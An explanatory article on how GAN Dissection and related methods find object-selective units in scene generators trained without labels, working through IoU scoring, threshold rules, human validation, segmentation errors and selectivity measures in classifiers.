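# Object-selective units in image generators trained on scenes without labels

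## Scene generators, units and what was and was not labelled

Object-selective units are channels inside a neural network that are more active where an image shows one kind of object, or one part of an object, than elsewhere. Some image generators develop them even though they are trained only to imitate photographs of one type of scene, without labels for the objects in the photographs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Generative Adversarial Networks*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found a channel in a kitchen generator, number 312 in the fourth layer, whose active region tends to fall where the top half of a stove appears in the finished picture. The match is loose, with an overlap score of 0.12 over many generated kitchens, where 1 would mean identical areas. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found several channels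 in the fifth layer of a kitchen generator that match ovens. The ovens came in various styles, so the channels did not correspond to one fixed pattern of pixels.

On the web page for *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked whether a computer draws a scene by composing it from objects or by replaying a stored image. They took channels for trees, domes, grass and towers in a generator of church images as evidence of at least some composition. But a picture can contain an oven even if no single channel corresponds to ovens, and a channel that does correspond to ovens may do nothing to produce them, so evidence about what pictures contain, what channels correspond to and what channels cause should be considered separately.

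### How a generator learns

The image generators are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Training involves two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator gives a score to an image, which may be a photograph or the generator's output. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator so that photographs score higher than generated images and adjusting the generator so that its images score higher. Both networks are differentiable, so it is possible to calculate how a small change in any weight would change the score. The generator's step uses this calculation, working back from the score through the pixels to the generator's weights.

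With *G* for the generator, *D* for the discriminator, *x* for a photograph and *z* for the random input, the version of the method that matters here turns on the gap between two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$$

Training the discriminator *D* widens the gap between its average score for real images and its average score for generated ones, under a penalty that keeps the score from changing too steeply between similar images. Training the generator narrows the gap by raising the average score for generated images. The generator learns about kitchens only through *D*'s score, which has no term for objects such as ovens.

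Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, trained the generators in which researchers first systematically mapped object-selective units. Their Progressive GAN starts with images of 4×4 pixels. After 800,000 photographs at that size, layers for 8×8 images are added, and the weight on their output rises from 0 to 1 over the next 800,000 photographs. Training continues for another 800,000 before the next doubling. Layer4 and layer5, the two that researchers have studied most, began training when a whole kitchen was 8 or 16 pixels wide. Like all the earlier layers, they kept changing as the images grew to 256×256.

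### From 512 random numbers to a kitchen

The finished network takes as input a vector of 512 random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution and scaled to a standard length. The first layer turns this vector into 512 grids of 4×4 positions, and the second layer recomputes them at the same size. The network then copies every value into a 2×2 block, which enlarges the grids to 8×8 for layer3 and layer4. It doubles them again to 16×16 for layer5 and layer6. Each of these six layers has 512 grids. After layer6, the number of grids shrinks as the resolution grows, until layer14 has 32 grids of 256×256 positions. A fifteenth layer mixes those 32 grids into the red, green and blue values of the picture. One position corresponds to a square of the picture 32 pixels wide in layer4 and 16 pixels wide in layer5.

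Each grid comes from one filter, a set of weights that the network applies identically at every position. The filter takes in a small neighbourhood of the previous layer, across all of that layer's grids. From here on, a unit is one such channel, meaning the filter and the grid of activations it produces. Layer4 of the kitchen generator therefore has 512 units, each with 64 activations per picture. After each 3×3 convolution, the network divides the values at a position by their root mean square across all units, so a unit's activation there depends on how active the other units are at the same position.

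"Object-selective" is a more accurate term for unit 312 than "stove detector", although the literature often speaks of detectors. "Detector" suits a unit in a network that classifies photographs, because the photograph exists first and the unit's activity depends on what is in it. In a generator, the unit's activity comes before the image. Bau and colleagues give the example of a unit whose active region coincides with lamp shades. When the unit becomes active, there is no lamp shade or image yet, and its activity is one step in calculating a picture that contains a lamp shade. The researcher generates the picture, locates the lamp shades in it, and then compares their position with the unit's activity. "Object-selective" describes the result of this comparison and leaves open what the unit contributes.

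### Information, single units and causes

A generator can be divided at any layer into two parts. The first turns the random input into that layer's activations, *r* = *h*(*z*), and the second turns those activations into the image, *x* = *f*(*r*). *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) observes that *r* must contain information about the ovens in *x*, because *f* computes the whole image from *r*. The same is true of the first layer, and even of the 512 random numbers at the input, where nobody expects any one number to represent ovens. Training a second network to predict ovens from layer5 can therefore show how easy the information is to extract, but it isn't needed to show that the information is there.

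Only measurement can show whether single units carry the information. Ovens could slightly shift the activity of all 512 units in a layer, with no unit standing out. As a made-up example, suppose an oven appears wherever unit A is more active than unit B, while each unit on its own is high about as often on ovens as on walls. Someone could then locate every oven by comparing the two units, but not by inspecting them one at a time. Bau and colleagues looked for a more convenient arrangement, in which the drawing of an object depends mainly on one set of a layer's units and is insensitive to the rest.

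Saying that an object depends on a unit is a stronger claim than saying that the unit is active where the object appears. All units in a layer are computed in parallel from the previous layer, so a unit may be active where ovens appear because it shares inputs with the units that produce them, even though later layers give it almost no weight. Another unit may be reliably active where ovens appear but contribute only the edge of the worktop beside them. To test whether units cause an object to appear, experimenters set them to zero or to a high value and see how the picture changes.

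Bau and colleagues chose to study the generator rather than the discriminator because a generator has to represent everything needed to approximate the photographs, whereas a discriminator has to represent only the differences between photographs and generated images.

### What "without labels" means

These generators were trained without object labels. The photographs had no outlines, captions or lists of contents, but they had been sorted by scene, partly by people.

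The photographs come from LSUN, which Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) built for research on image recognition. For each scene category, they searched Google Images for the category's name combined with each of 696 adjectives, such as "messy" or "sunny", and gathered nearly 100 million image addresses. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered questions such as "Is this a kitchen" for a sample of the images, and a label counted only if two workers agreed on it. Yu and colleagues then trained a classifier on the answers and ran it on the remaining images. They accepted images above the score at which 95% of a labelled test sample were truly positive, rejected those below a score under which only 1% of the positives fell, and sent the rest to another round of questions and training. On average, one human answer settled about 40 images. The labels still contain errors, as trained experts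 who checked eleven of LSUN's object categories found roughly 90% of them correct.

The classifiers in this loop built on AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two networks known for being trained on photographs labelled by object. Object labels therefore indirectly influenced which photographs were included among the kitchens, but they gave the generator no information about where in a kitchen the oven is, or that the oven is separate from the cupboards.

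Bau and colleagues report that LSUN contains 2.21 million photographs of kitchens and 1.26 million of outdoor churches. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 2,212,277 training photographs of kitchens but only 126,227 of outdoor churches, so Bau and colleagues seem to have misplaced the decimal point in the church figure. Karras and colleagues trained a separate generator for each LSUN category. For every category except bedrooms and dogs, they used 100,000 photographs and their mirror images. The originals are less than a twentieth of the kitchen photographs and about four fifths of the church photographs.

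Human labels are used again after training, to identify which units match which objects. Bau and colleagues did this with a segmentation network, a separate program that assigns each pixel of an image to an object, part or material. This network was trained on scenes in which people had marked and named the objects. A unit can be named only if it matches something in the network's vocabulary, but the vocabulary has no effect on the units themselves.

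### Earlier findings in other networks

Researchers had found object-selective units in networks trained without object labels before anyone looked for them in scene generators. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from an intermediate code, on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had nine layers and a billion connections, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. They then used 37,000 test images, 13,026 of which showed faces, to measure how well each neuron alone, at the best of 20 thresholds, separated faces from everything else.

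The best neuron correctly classified images as containing a face or not 81.7% of the time. Answering "no face" every time scores 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters cut from the training images scores 74.0%. The best neuron in the same network before training scores 67.0%, so training accounts for nearly 15 points. For cat faces the best neuron reached about 75%, and for human bodies about 77%. When Le and colleagues removed every training image in which a standard face detector found a face, the best score on faces fell to 72.5%, so the selectivity depended on what the training images showed and not on the architecture alone.

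Unlike a generator's units, the neurons in Le and colleagues' network respond to an existing image. The network also does not share weights between positions, so each neuron covers one region of the image, whereas a convolutional unit covers all of it. The training data differ too. Le and colleagues objected that earlier work on face detectors used aligned images from one selected category, which already involves some supervision. Part of that objection could also be made to a training set of only kitchens, although LSUN's photographs are not aligned.

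The closer precedent is a classifier that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues studied in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), a convolutional network trained to assign 2.4 million photographs to 205 scene categories. They showed paid workers the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each unit and asked what the regions had in common. Many of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage responded to buildings, lamps, people and other objects not named in the training labels, while 115 did not detect objects. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most useful one for recognising a scene category, and at 0.54 with how often it occurred in a set of annotated scenes.

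Those correlations suggest that scene labels may have taught classifiers to distinguish objects indirectly, since detecting beds and ovens helps tell bedrooms from kitchens. Bau and colleagues raised this possibility and turned to GANs to test it. A GAN trained only on kitchens never has to distinguish them from other scenes, only real kitchen images from generated ones. If its generator still has units for ovens, those units cannot depend on learning to choose between scene labels.

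### Diffusion models

Diffusion models replaced GANs as the leading image generators in the early 2020s. To train one, researchers mix a photograph *x*₀ with random noise *ε* in some proportion to get a noisy image *a*·*x*₀ + *b*·*ε*, and adjust a network, the denoiser, to estimate *ε* from that image. Generation starts from pure noise. The denoiser estimates the noise, the program removes part of it, and the cycle repeats, often dozens of times, until a picture remains. A unit in the denoiser therefore has a new activation map at every step. The denoiser's input is the partly formed picture, and late in the process an oven may already be recognisable in it, which somewhat weakens the objection to the word "detect". Many diffusion models also train on captions that name objects, so "without labels" does not apply to them even in the limited sense in which it applies to the kitchen generator.

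## Measuring which units match which objects

Dissection gives a unit a name, such as "oven" or "tree", and a score for how well the name fits. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed it for classifiers in *Network Dissection*. Because a classifier takes photographs as input, they could test its units on photographs in which people had already outlined objects, parts and materials. A newly generated image has no such outlines, so Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced the hand-labelled collection with a segmentation network, as they explain on the project page *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*.

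### From activation map to name

Dissecting a generator starts with a sample of its pictures, 1,000 of them in the 2018 paper by Bau and colleagues. While the generator computes each picture, the program records the maps of all the units in one layer. The segmentation network, published by Xiao and colleagues in 2018, then processes the finished picture and produces a mask for every concept in its vocabulary. The mask is 1 at pixels that show the concept and 0 elsewhere.

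A unit's map is much coarser than this mask, so the program enlarges the map to the size of the picture, blending neighbouring values so that there are no hard edges between blocks. It then applies a threshold, and the pixels above the threshold form the unit's active region. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU, of the active region and the concept's mask. With *a*ᵤ(*x*, *p*) for the enlarged activation of unit *u* at pixel *p* of picture *x*, *t* for the threshold and *s*꜀(*x*, *p*) for the mask of concept *c*, the formula is

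$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{P}_{x,p}\left[\,s_c(x,p) \wedge (a_u(x,p) > t)\,\right]}{\mathbb{P}_{x,p}\left[\,s_c(x,p) \vee (a_u(x,p) > t)\,\right]}$$

The score is the share of all pixels in the sample that lie in both the concept and the unit's active region, divided by the share that lie in at least one of them. The program computes this score for every pair of unit and concept. It names each unit after the concept with the highest score, unless that score is below a threshold.

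The vocabulary in the 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues has 335 object classes, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. For every object class, the program draws a box around each connected patch and adds the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box as parts. Four halves for each of the 335 classes would account for 1,340 of the parts, leaving only about a hundred with names of their own. A "part unit" in the results below is therefore usually one that matches one side of an object.

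In a picture of only 16 squares, for example, a unit might be active in all four squares of the third row.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wall | wall | wall | wall |
| 2 | wall | wall | wall | wall |
| 3 | worktop, active | stove, active | stove, active | stove, active |
| 4 | cupboard | stove | stove | stove |

The stove covers six squares and the active region four, and they share three. Together they cover 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 squares, so the IoU for "stove" is 3/7, or 0.43. The top half of the stove covers three squares, all of them active, so its IoU is 3/4, or 0.75. The program would name this unit "top half of a stove". If we add a second picture that has no stove but in which the unit is active in two squares, the overlap stays at three squares while both unions grow by two. The scores fall to 3/9 (0.33) for the stove and 3/6 (0.50) for its top half. The formula pools the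 pixels of all the pictures, so activity in pictures without stoves lowers both scores.

### Setting the threshold

The result depends on where the threshold lies, and the two main papers on generators use different rules. In 2020 Bau and colleagues gave each unit one threshold for all concepts, the level that only the top 1% of its activations exceed, counted over all positions and pictures:

$$t_u = \max\{\,t : \mathbb{P}_{x,p}[a_u(x,p) > t] \ge 0.01\,\}$$

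The original method for classifiers worked in the same way with the top 0.5%.

This rule limits the score for large concepts. Every unit's active region covers 1% of the pixels in the sample. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels, the overlap is at most 1% and the union at least 10%, so the IoU cannot exceed 0.10, even if the unit is active only on that concept. A concept that covers more than a quarter of the pixels cannot reach an IoU of 0.04.

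The 2018 rule has no such limit, because it sets a separate threshold for every pair of unit and concept. Let *A*ₜ be the yes-or-no variable for whether a pixel's activation is above *t*. The threshold is then

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(A_t;\, s_c)}{H(A_t,\, s_c)}$$

Here *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a pixel is active reduces the uncertainty about whether it shows the concept. *H* is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the two together. Their ratio is 0 if the active region and the concept are statistically independent and 1 if each fully determines the other. A unit that is active everywhere except on tables would also have a ratio of 1 for tables, but its IoU would be 0, so the program would not label it "table". The threshold depends on the concept, so the same unit can have a large active region when tested against "floor" and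 a small one when tested against "lamp". Bau and colleagues chose the thresholds on a separate set of pictures so that the fitting would not inflate the scores.

The thresholds also differ. The 2020 paper lists units with an IoU above 0.04, while the 2018 paper requires an IoU above 0.05 and a pixel accuracy above 0.75. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels on which the active region and the mask agree. For "stove" in the two small pictures above, they agree on 26 of 32 squares, or 0.81. A unit that is never active would have an accuracy above 0.75 for any concept that covers less than a quarter of the pixels, so this condition mainly excludes units with large, badly placed active regions.

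These cutoffs are conventions, and both allow quite loose matches. In the 2017 work on classifiers, Bau and colleagues found that changing the cutoff changed the number of matched units in every network but left the ranking of the networks stable. This is some reason to trust comparisons between counts more than the counts themselves, provided both counts use the same rule. Scores from 2018 and 2020 are not directly comparable. Under the 2020 rule, an IoU of 0.34, the highest quoted below, would be possible only for a concept that covered less than 3% of the pixels.

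### What the units of the kitchen generator match

For layer5 of the kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues report 19 units that match objects, 41 that match parts of objects, one for a material and six for colours. Together these would be about one in eight of the layer's 512 units.

The 2020 figures are more likely to be counts of distinct concepts than of units, and each concept may have many units. According to the same paragraph, many units match "oven" and "chair", which would leave few for other objects if there were only 19 units. *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau's 2021 doctoral thesis, has a similar chart for a kitchen generator. The summary beside it lists 14 objects, 33 parts, one material and six colours, which are counts of the different names along the axis. The bars show how many units match each name, on a scale that goes up to 18. If the 2020 figures are of the same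 kind, layer5 has units for 67 different concepts, and the number of matched units is larger.

The objects in the thesis's chart are ovens, chairs, windows, doors, people, exhaust hoods, microwaves, refrigerators, kitchen islands, ceilings, lamps, stoves, floors and work surfaces. Of the 33 parts, 32 are halves of objects, such as the top of a refrigerator or the left side of a stove. Sinks are missing, although most kitchens have one. The generator could still represent sinks. A sink could depend on many units that each match it poorly, or the segmentation network could be bad at finding sinks in generated pictures.

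The best matches that Bau and colleagues show come from other rooms. Unit 65 in layer3 of a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, and unit 37 in layer4 of a living-room generator matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29. In a short companion paper, *On the Units of GANs*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) give 0.28 for the same sofa unit, so a difference of 0.01 between two units probably means little. The examples they print for layer4 of the kitchen generator, including stove unit 312, are weaker, at 0.11 to 0.15.

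The scores are modest partly because the maps are coarse. Each square in a layer3 or layer4 map is 32 pixels wide, so no threshold can make the map match the outline of a chair leg. A unit could contribute to every chair in the sample and still overlap poorly with the chairs' exact shapes.

Many units usually match the same object. In layer3 of the dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units match tables or parts of tables. In layer4 of the living-room generator, 65 of 512 match sofas. The chart for this layer shows no more than 24 units for any one concept, so the 65 must include units that match halves of sofas. Dissection scores each unit alone, so it cannot show whether these units all do the same thing or specialize, for example by position or style of sofa.

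The strongest evidence that a unit follows a kind of object, and not a recurring pattern of pixels, is the variety in the pictures that activate it. The tables that match unit 65 differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, and Bau and colleagues write that being tables is the only obvious thing they have in common. In the kitchen generator, the stools that appear where a chair unit is active vary in colour and shape, and the ovens vary in style. The authors looked at a few of the most activating pictures for a few selected units. They did not measure variety across all the matched units, so it is unclear how typical the table unit is.

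### How the matches change from layer to layer

Bau and colleagues give full counts for four layers of the living-room generator under the 2018 rule. Here the numbers do refer to units.

| Layer | Units | Matching objects | Matching parts | Matching materials | Share with any match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer1 | 512 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4% |
| layer4 | 512 | 86 | 149 | 10 | 48% |
| layer7 | 256 | 59 | 48 | 9 | 45% |
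| layer10 | 128 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 30% |

In layer1, one step away from the random input, only two units match anything, and both match the top half of ceilings. By layer4, nearly half of the units match something. The low count in layer1 suggests that luck alone does not give nearly every unit a match, even though the program keeps the best of well over a thousand scores for each unit. Layer1 is an imperfect control, though, because its maps have only 4×4 positions and therefore fewer ways to fit an object. A better control is to mix the units of a layer and dissect the mixtures, as the 2017 paper did for a classifier.

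The share of units with a match hardly changes between layer4 and layer7, but units that match whole objects rise from 17% to 23% of all units, while those that match parts fall from 29% to 19%. Some of this shift may be due to resolution, because layer7 maps have 32×32 positions and can follow the outline of a whole object more closely.

Bau and colleagues describe layers from layer10 onwards as dominated by materials, edges and colours. This does not quite fit layer10, where 19 units match objects and only 11 match materials. The description may still fit the other 90 units, which have no match, since the 2018 vocabulary had no entries for edges or colours. Layer10 units still match objects such as ceilings, windows, paintings and floors, but none match the sofas and fireplaces found in earlier layers.

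The kitchen generator has a similar rise and fall. Its layer5 has units for more distinct objects and parts than any other layer. In the living-room generator, the variety of objects is greatest in layer4 to layer6. Both peaks are in the middle of the network, far from both the random input and the layers that determine single pixels.

### Differences between scenes

The names also depend on what the generator draws. Bau and colleagues found the following numbers of distinct concepts in layer4 of four generators, each trained on a different category of scene.

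| Scene | Objects | Parts | Materials | Examples, with IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference room | 12 | 27 | 4 | table 0.30, lower half of a person 0.21, seat 0.13 |
| Dining room | 10 | 29 | 2 | table 0.31, left half of a chandelier 0.21, left half of a chair 0.19 |
| Kitchen | 6 | 34 | 2 | bottom half of a cabinet 0.15, top half of a stove 0.12 |
| Outdoor church | 7 | 13 | 2 | tree 0.32, grass 0.25, dome 0.07 |

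Only the conference-room list includes monitors and projection screens, only the dining-room list includes chandeliers and plates, and only the church list includes domes and steps. All three indoor generators have units for ceilings, floors, walls and windows, or for halves of them. The conference-room generator has separate units for torsos and for the upper and lower halves of people, and the paper's web page mentions one for business suits.

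All four generators have the same architecture and were measured with the same segmentation network and vocabulary, so the differences must come from what each generator learned to draw. Some of these differences were almost inevitable, because a unit can match domes only if there are domes in the pictures, and a kitchen generator draws none. A more informative result is that units in the same layer, after the same training procedure, match domes in one generator and stoves in another, so the architecture alone doesn't determine which objects a layer's units match.

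In the layer4 kitchen list, the six whole objects are ceilings, floors, windows, people, work surfaces and tables. Stoves, refrigerators, microwaves and cabinets appear only as halves. In the thesis chart, ovens, stoves, refrigerators and microwaves appear as whole objects. The chart closely matches the 2020 figures, which suggests that it shows layer5. If it does, units for whole appliances may first appear in that layer. But the difference could also arise because layer5's maps are twice as fine or because the threshold rule is different. The change of rule could also explain why units for all four halves of walls appear in the layer4 list and none in the thesis chart. If walls cover much of a kitchen picture, an active region limited to 1% of the picture would match them poorly.

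### Checking the names with people

Bau and colleagues compared the names with human judgement for one layer, layer4 of a living-room generator. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the pictures that most activated a unit, with the active patches highlighted, and asked them to describe the patches in one or two words. They collected 3,728 answers for the 512 units, between five and nine per unit. For 201 units, at least half of the answers used the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker".

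Dissection had given 154 of these 201 units a name with an IoU above 0.05. For 104 of them, the name was the word the workers had chosen. Most of the other 50 names differed only slightly, such as "ottoman" for "sofa", "curtain" for "window" or "painting" for "picture". Other workers then rated both sets of names for accuracy. Most raters accepted 149 of the 154 names from dissection and the human word for all 201 units.

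That is an acceptance rate of nearly 97%, but it excludes the 47 units that people could name and dissection could not. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 149 of 201, or 74%. This is close to the 71% that Bau and colleagues reported in 2017 for the last convolutional layer of a classifier, where raters also judged names for units that people had found interpretable. In that study, a second group of raters accepted only 91% of the descriptions people had written.

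The calculation also leaves out units that dissection named but people did not agree on a word for. The table of layers above lists 245 named units for layer4 of a living-room generator. If the human check used this generator, no single word reached half of the answers for at least 91 of these units. Some may be correctly named after things people describe in many ways, such as the lower right part of a ceiling. Others may be poor matches that happened to pass the threshold. Bau and colleagues report ratings only for the 201 units with an agreed word, so the accuracy of the remaining names is unknown.

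Checks that rely on the most activating images have a further weakness, which is that they can give a perfect score to a description that is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 measures of how well a description fits a unit. It tested whether each score falls when the description is made too narrow, by randomly deleting half of the concept's labels, or too broad, by adding labels that do not belong. IoU was one of only five measures to pass both tests. Asking people whether the description fits the most activating images was among the measures that failed. The paper gives the example of a unit that is active only on cats and dogs. All its top images show animals, so "animal" gets a perfect score on this measure, just as "pet" does. On a small set of six images, the IoU is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". The experiments used networks that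 process images or text, not image generators, but the argument about the measures does not depend on the type of network.

Raters rejected five of the names that dissection gave to units in the living-room generator. For one unit, people saw mostly sofas in the 20 most activating pictures and called it a sofa unit. Dissection used 1,000 pictures, in which the active region fell mostly on ceilings, and called it a ceiling unit. Bau and colleagues trace all five disagreements to this difference in the number of pictures. Dissection probably describes the unit's usual behavior better here, even though the disagreement counts against it in the comparison.

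### Errors of the segmentation network

Every IoU in this section measures agreement with the segmentation network, which makes many mistakes. Bau and colleagues report that the network's own mean IoU is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. These are averages over many classes, so the figure for a particular object may be much higher or lower. A unit whose active region perfectly matched the real outlines of all tables would score only as high as the network itself does on tables, so a score such as 0.34 should not be compared with an ideal of 1.

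Systematic errors in the masks can raise a unit's score, although random errors tend to lower it. If the segmentation network regularly labels the cushions of an armchair as a sofa, a unit that is active on cushions will have a higher IoU for sofas, and the IoU alone can't distinguish this from a real match.

The fixed vocabulary causes a different kind of error. Unit 11 in layer4 of the living-room generator is consistently active on the white bars at the top and bottom of pictures, which look like the letterbox bars around a widescreen film. People immediately agreed on a description of the unit, but dissection could not name it confidently because the segmentation network has no label for such bars. Missing labels account for some of the 47 units that only people could name, so the number of matched units in a layer underestimates how many respond to something recognisable.

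Distorted pictures are a more serious problem because they lead to wrong names, not just missing ones. The segmentation network learned from photographs, so its labels become unreliable when a picture doesn't look like a photograph. Bau and colleagues had this problem with an older type of GAN, a WGAN-GP that Karras and colleagues had trained on bedrooms as a baseline. Its bedrooms are often badly warped, and dissection matched some of its units to "sky", "ground" and "building".

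To remove spurious matches, Bau and colleagues filtered out units that are most active in unrealistic pictures. For each unit, they generated 200,000 pictures and kept the 10,000 that activated it most. They compared these with 50,000 real photographs using the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two collections of images are in the features of an image-recognition network. A high FID means that the unit is most active in pictures that do not look like photographs. For the bedroom generator, they ignored all units with an FID of 55 or more, which removed the spurious matches to sky, ground and buildings. This cut-off has no general justification, and they note that a suitable value depends on the photographs that the generator imitates. The filter also discards whole units, including any that match an object correctly in the less distorted pictures.

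"Sky" also appears in the lists for the dining-room and living-room generators, which are Progressive GANs that produce much more realistic pictures. Some of it may be sky the generator drew behind a window, in which case the name is right. The segmentation network may also have mistaken a pale wall or a bright pane of glass for sky, and the published counts don't separate these cases.

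## How selective the matched units are

A unit can be matched to the right object and still detect it poorly. Precision is the share of the unit's active region that lies on the object, and recall is the share of the object that the active region covers. The IoU combines the two, so the same score can reflect different precision and recall for large and small objects.

### What a score of 0.04 means

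In 2020 Bau and colleagues listed a unit if its IoU was above 0.04, with an active region covering 1% of all the pixels in the sample. For an object of a given size, these figures determine the precision and recall of a unit that only just passes. If the object covers a share *c* of the pixels and the overlap covers a share *i*, then

$$\frac{i}{0.01 + c - i} = 0.04 \quad\Rightarrow\quad i = \frac{0.04\,(0.01 + c)}{1.04}$$

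Precision is *i*/0.01 and recall is *i*/*c*. The last column below gives the IoU of a unit whose active region is unrelated to the object.

| Object's share of the pixels | Precision | Recall | IoU by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 8% | 0.005 |
| 5% | 23% | 5% | 0.008 |
| 10% | 42% | 4% | 0.009 |
| 20% | 81% | 4% | 0.010 |

If cabinets fill a tenth of the pixels in a sample of kitchens, a unit that barely passes for "cabinet" has 42% of its active region on cabinets, about four times the chance level, and covers 4% of the cabinets. If microwaves fill a hundredth of the pixels, a unit that barely passes for "microwave" has only 8% of its active region on microwaves, though that is still nearly eight times the chance level. A bare pass is therefore decent evidence that the unit is related to the object, but the object may account for only a small part of the unit's activity.

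The margin over chance is also smaller than the table suggests. The chance values apply to one concept chosen in advance, whereas dissection keeps the best match from more than 1,800 concepts. Kitchens have a regular layout, so a unit that was active near the top of every picture, whatever was there, would overlap with ceilings much more than chance predicts.

The low recall is partly a product of the fixed 1% region. Scores under the 2018 rule, which has no such limit, are easier to interpret after conversion to F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

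$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1 + \mathrm{IoU}}$$

The best table unit in the dining-room generator has an IoU of 0.34, which corresponds to an F1 of 0.51. If its active region and the tables had the same total area, about half of the active region would fall on tables, and about half of the table area would be covered. Stove unit 312 has an IoU of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.21. Coarse maps and segmentation errors account for part of the gap between these scores and a perfect match.

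### A window unit tested on whole pictures

Bau and colleagues also tested one unit of the kitchen generator, unit 314, as a classifier. This unit matches parts of windows. They took 800 generated kitchens in which windows filled more than 5% of the picture, according to the segmentation network, and 800 in which they did not. For each picture, they recorded the unit's highest activation at any position and predicted a large window if this peak was above 8.03. The prediction was right for 78.2% of the pictures, compared with 50% for guessing.

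That leaves about 350 errors in 1,600 pictures. Many are misses, in which the generator draws large windows while unit 314 is inactive. Bau and colleagues suggest that other units may produce the windows in those pictures. If every error were a miss, the unit would have missed 44% of the pictures with large windows, so its actual miss rate is at most 44%.

Some features of the test make the unit look worse than it is, and others make it look better. The pictures without large windows may contain small ones, and activity on a small window counts as an error. But the test ignores position, so a peak on the worktop counts as a success if there is a large window elsewhere in the picture. Because the two groups are the same size, the test also doesn't reflect how common large windows are. If the unit errs equally often in both groups, more than about 22% of all generated kitchens must have a large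 window for a peak above the threshold to make one more likely than not.

The authors chose this single unit as an example and give no such figures for the other matched units in the generator.

### Butterfly and bus units in classifiers

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, ran a much larger set of tests on classifiers. Most of their results come from AlexNet, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They recorded its activations on the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly and analysed 233 units in the last convolutional layer, conv5, and 4,977 in the two layers after it, fc6 and fc7. A unit in fc6 or fc7 has one activation per photograph instead of a map. How selective the network appeared depended heavily on the measure used.

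| Measure | Definition | Result in AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the top 60 | Largest share of the 60 most activating photographs that belongs to one class | Above 0.9 for 14 units in fc7 |
| Mean selectivity | Mean activation on one class minus the mean on all others, divided by their sum | Above 0.9 for 1,487 units in fc7 |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of a class that activates the unit more than any photograph outside the class | 0.08 at best |
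| Maximum informedness | Share of a class above a threshold minus the share of all other photographs above it, at the best threshold | 0.91 at best |
| Localist selectivity | Every member of a class activates the unit more than every other photograph | No unit |

Two thirds of the fc7 units examined look highly selective by mean selectivity. But a unit can score high on this measure while staying inactive on nearly all images of its preferred class. Suppose one butterfly photograph in ten gives an activation of 10 and the other nine give 0, for an average of 1. If photographs of everything else average 0.05, the score is (1 − 0.05)/(1 + 0.05), or 0.90, although the unit is inactive on 90% of butterfly photographs.

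The precision of the top 60 has a similar weakness. For unit 1199 in fc6, 59 of the 60 most activating photographs show monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. Zhou and colleagues called a unit an object detector if its precision exceeded 0.75, so by their standard unit 1199 detects butterflies. But those 59 are only about 5% of the 1,241 photographs of monarch butterflies in the full set of 721,536. The rest are spread over the unit's whole range of activations, and 72 do not activate it at all.

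Gale and colleagues then took the unit to which dissection gave the highest IoU for "bus" in each of three classifiers, and plotted its activations on ImageNet photographs, which include school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. All three units were more active on buses than on other photographs, by average factors of about 3.2, 3.5 and 10. But buses made up none of the 60 most activating photographs for one unit, 27% for another and 53% for the third. The third unit belongs to VGG-16, a network trained to recognise scenes, and its 53% is still below the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required.

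In another test, a program generated images that activated a unit as strongly as possible, and volunteers judged whether the images showed an object. At least 80% of the volunteers saw an object for only 4.3% of conv5 units and 3.1% of fc6 units, compared with 59% of output units, which are trained to represent named classes. When volunteers agreed on an object for a conv5 unit, it matched the class of the unit's most activating photograph in only about a third of cases.

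### False alarms and base rates

Unit 3290 has the highest informedness of any unit in the network Gale and colleagues studied, at 0.91 for monarch butterflies. Yet they report that over 99% of the photographs above its best threshold are not monarch butterflies. This is mainly because monarchs are rare, making up only 1,241 of the 721,536 photographs, or one in 581.

Suppose that the unit's activation exceeds the threshold for all 1,241 butterfly photographs. An informedness of 0.91 then means that it also exceeds the threshold for 9% of the other photographs, or about 64,800. So 98.1% of the photographs above the threshold don't show butterflies. If half of all the photographs showed butterflies, that figure would be only 8% for the same unit and threshold.

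This calculation also shows that "over 99%" does not fit the other figures. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so at a fixed informedness, a lower hit rate means a lower false-alarm rate and a smaller wrong share. At an informedness of 0.91, the wrong share is at most 98.1%. Gale and colleagues also give "over 99%" for unit 1199, whose informedness is 0.82. With 72 butterflies at zero activation, its hit rate is at most 94.2%, so its false-alarm rate is at most 12.2% and its wrong share at most 98.7%. A threshold just above zero would raise the wrong share to about 99.0% but lower the informedness to about 0.77.

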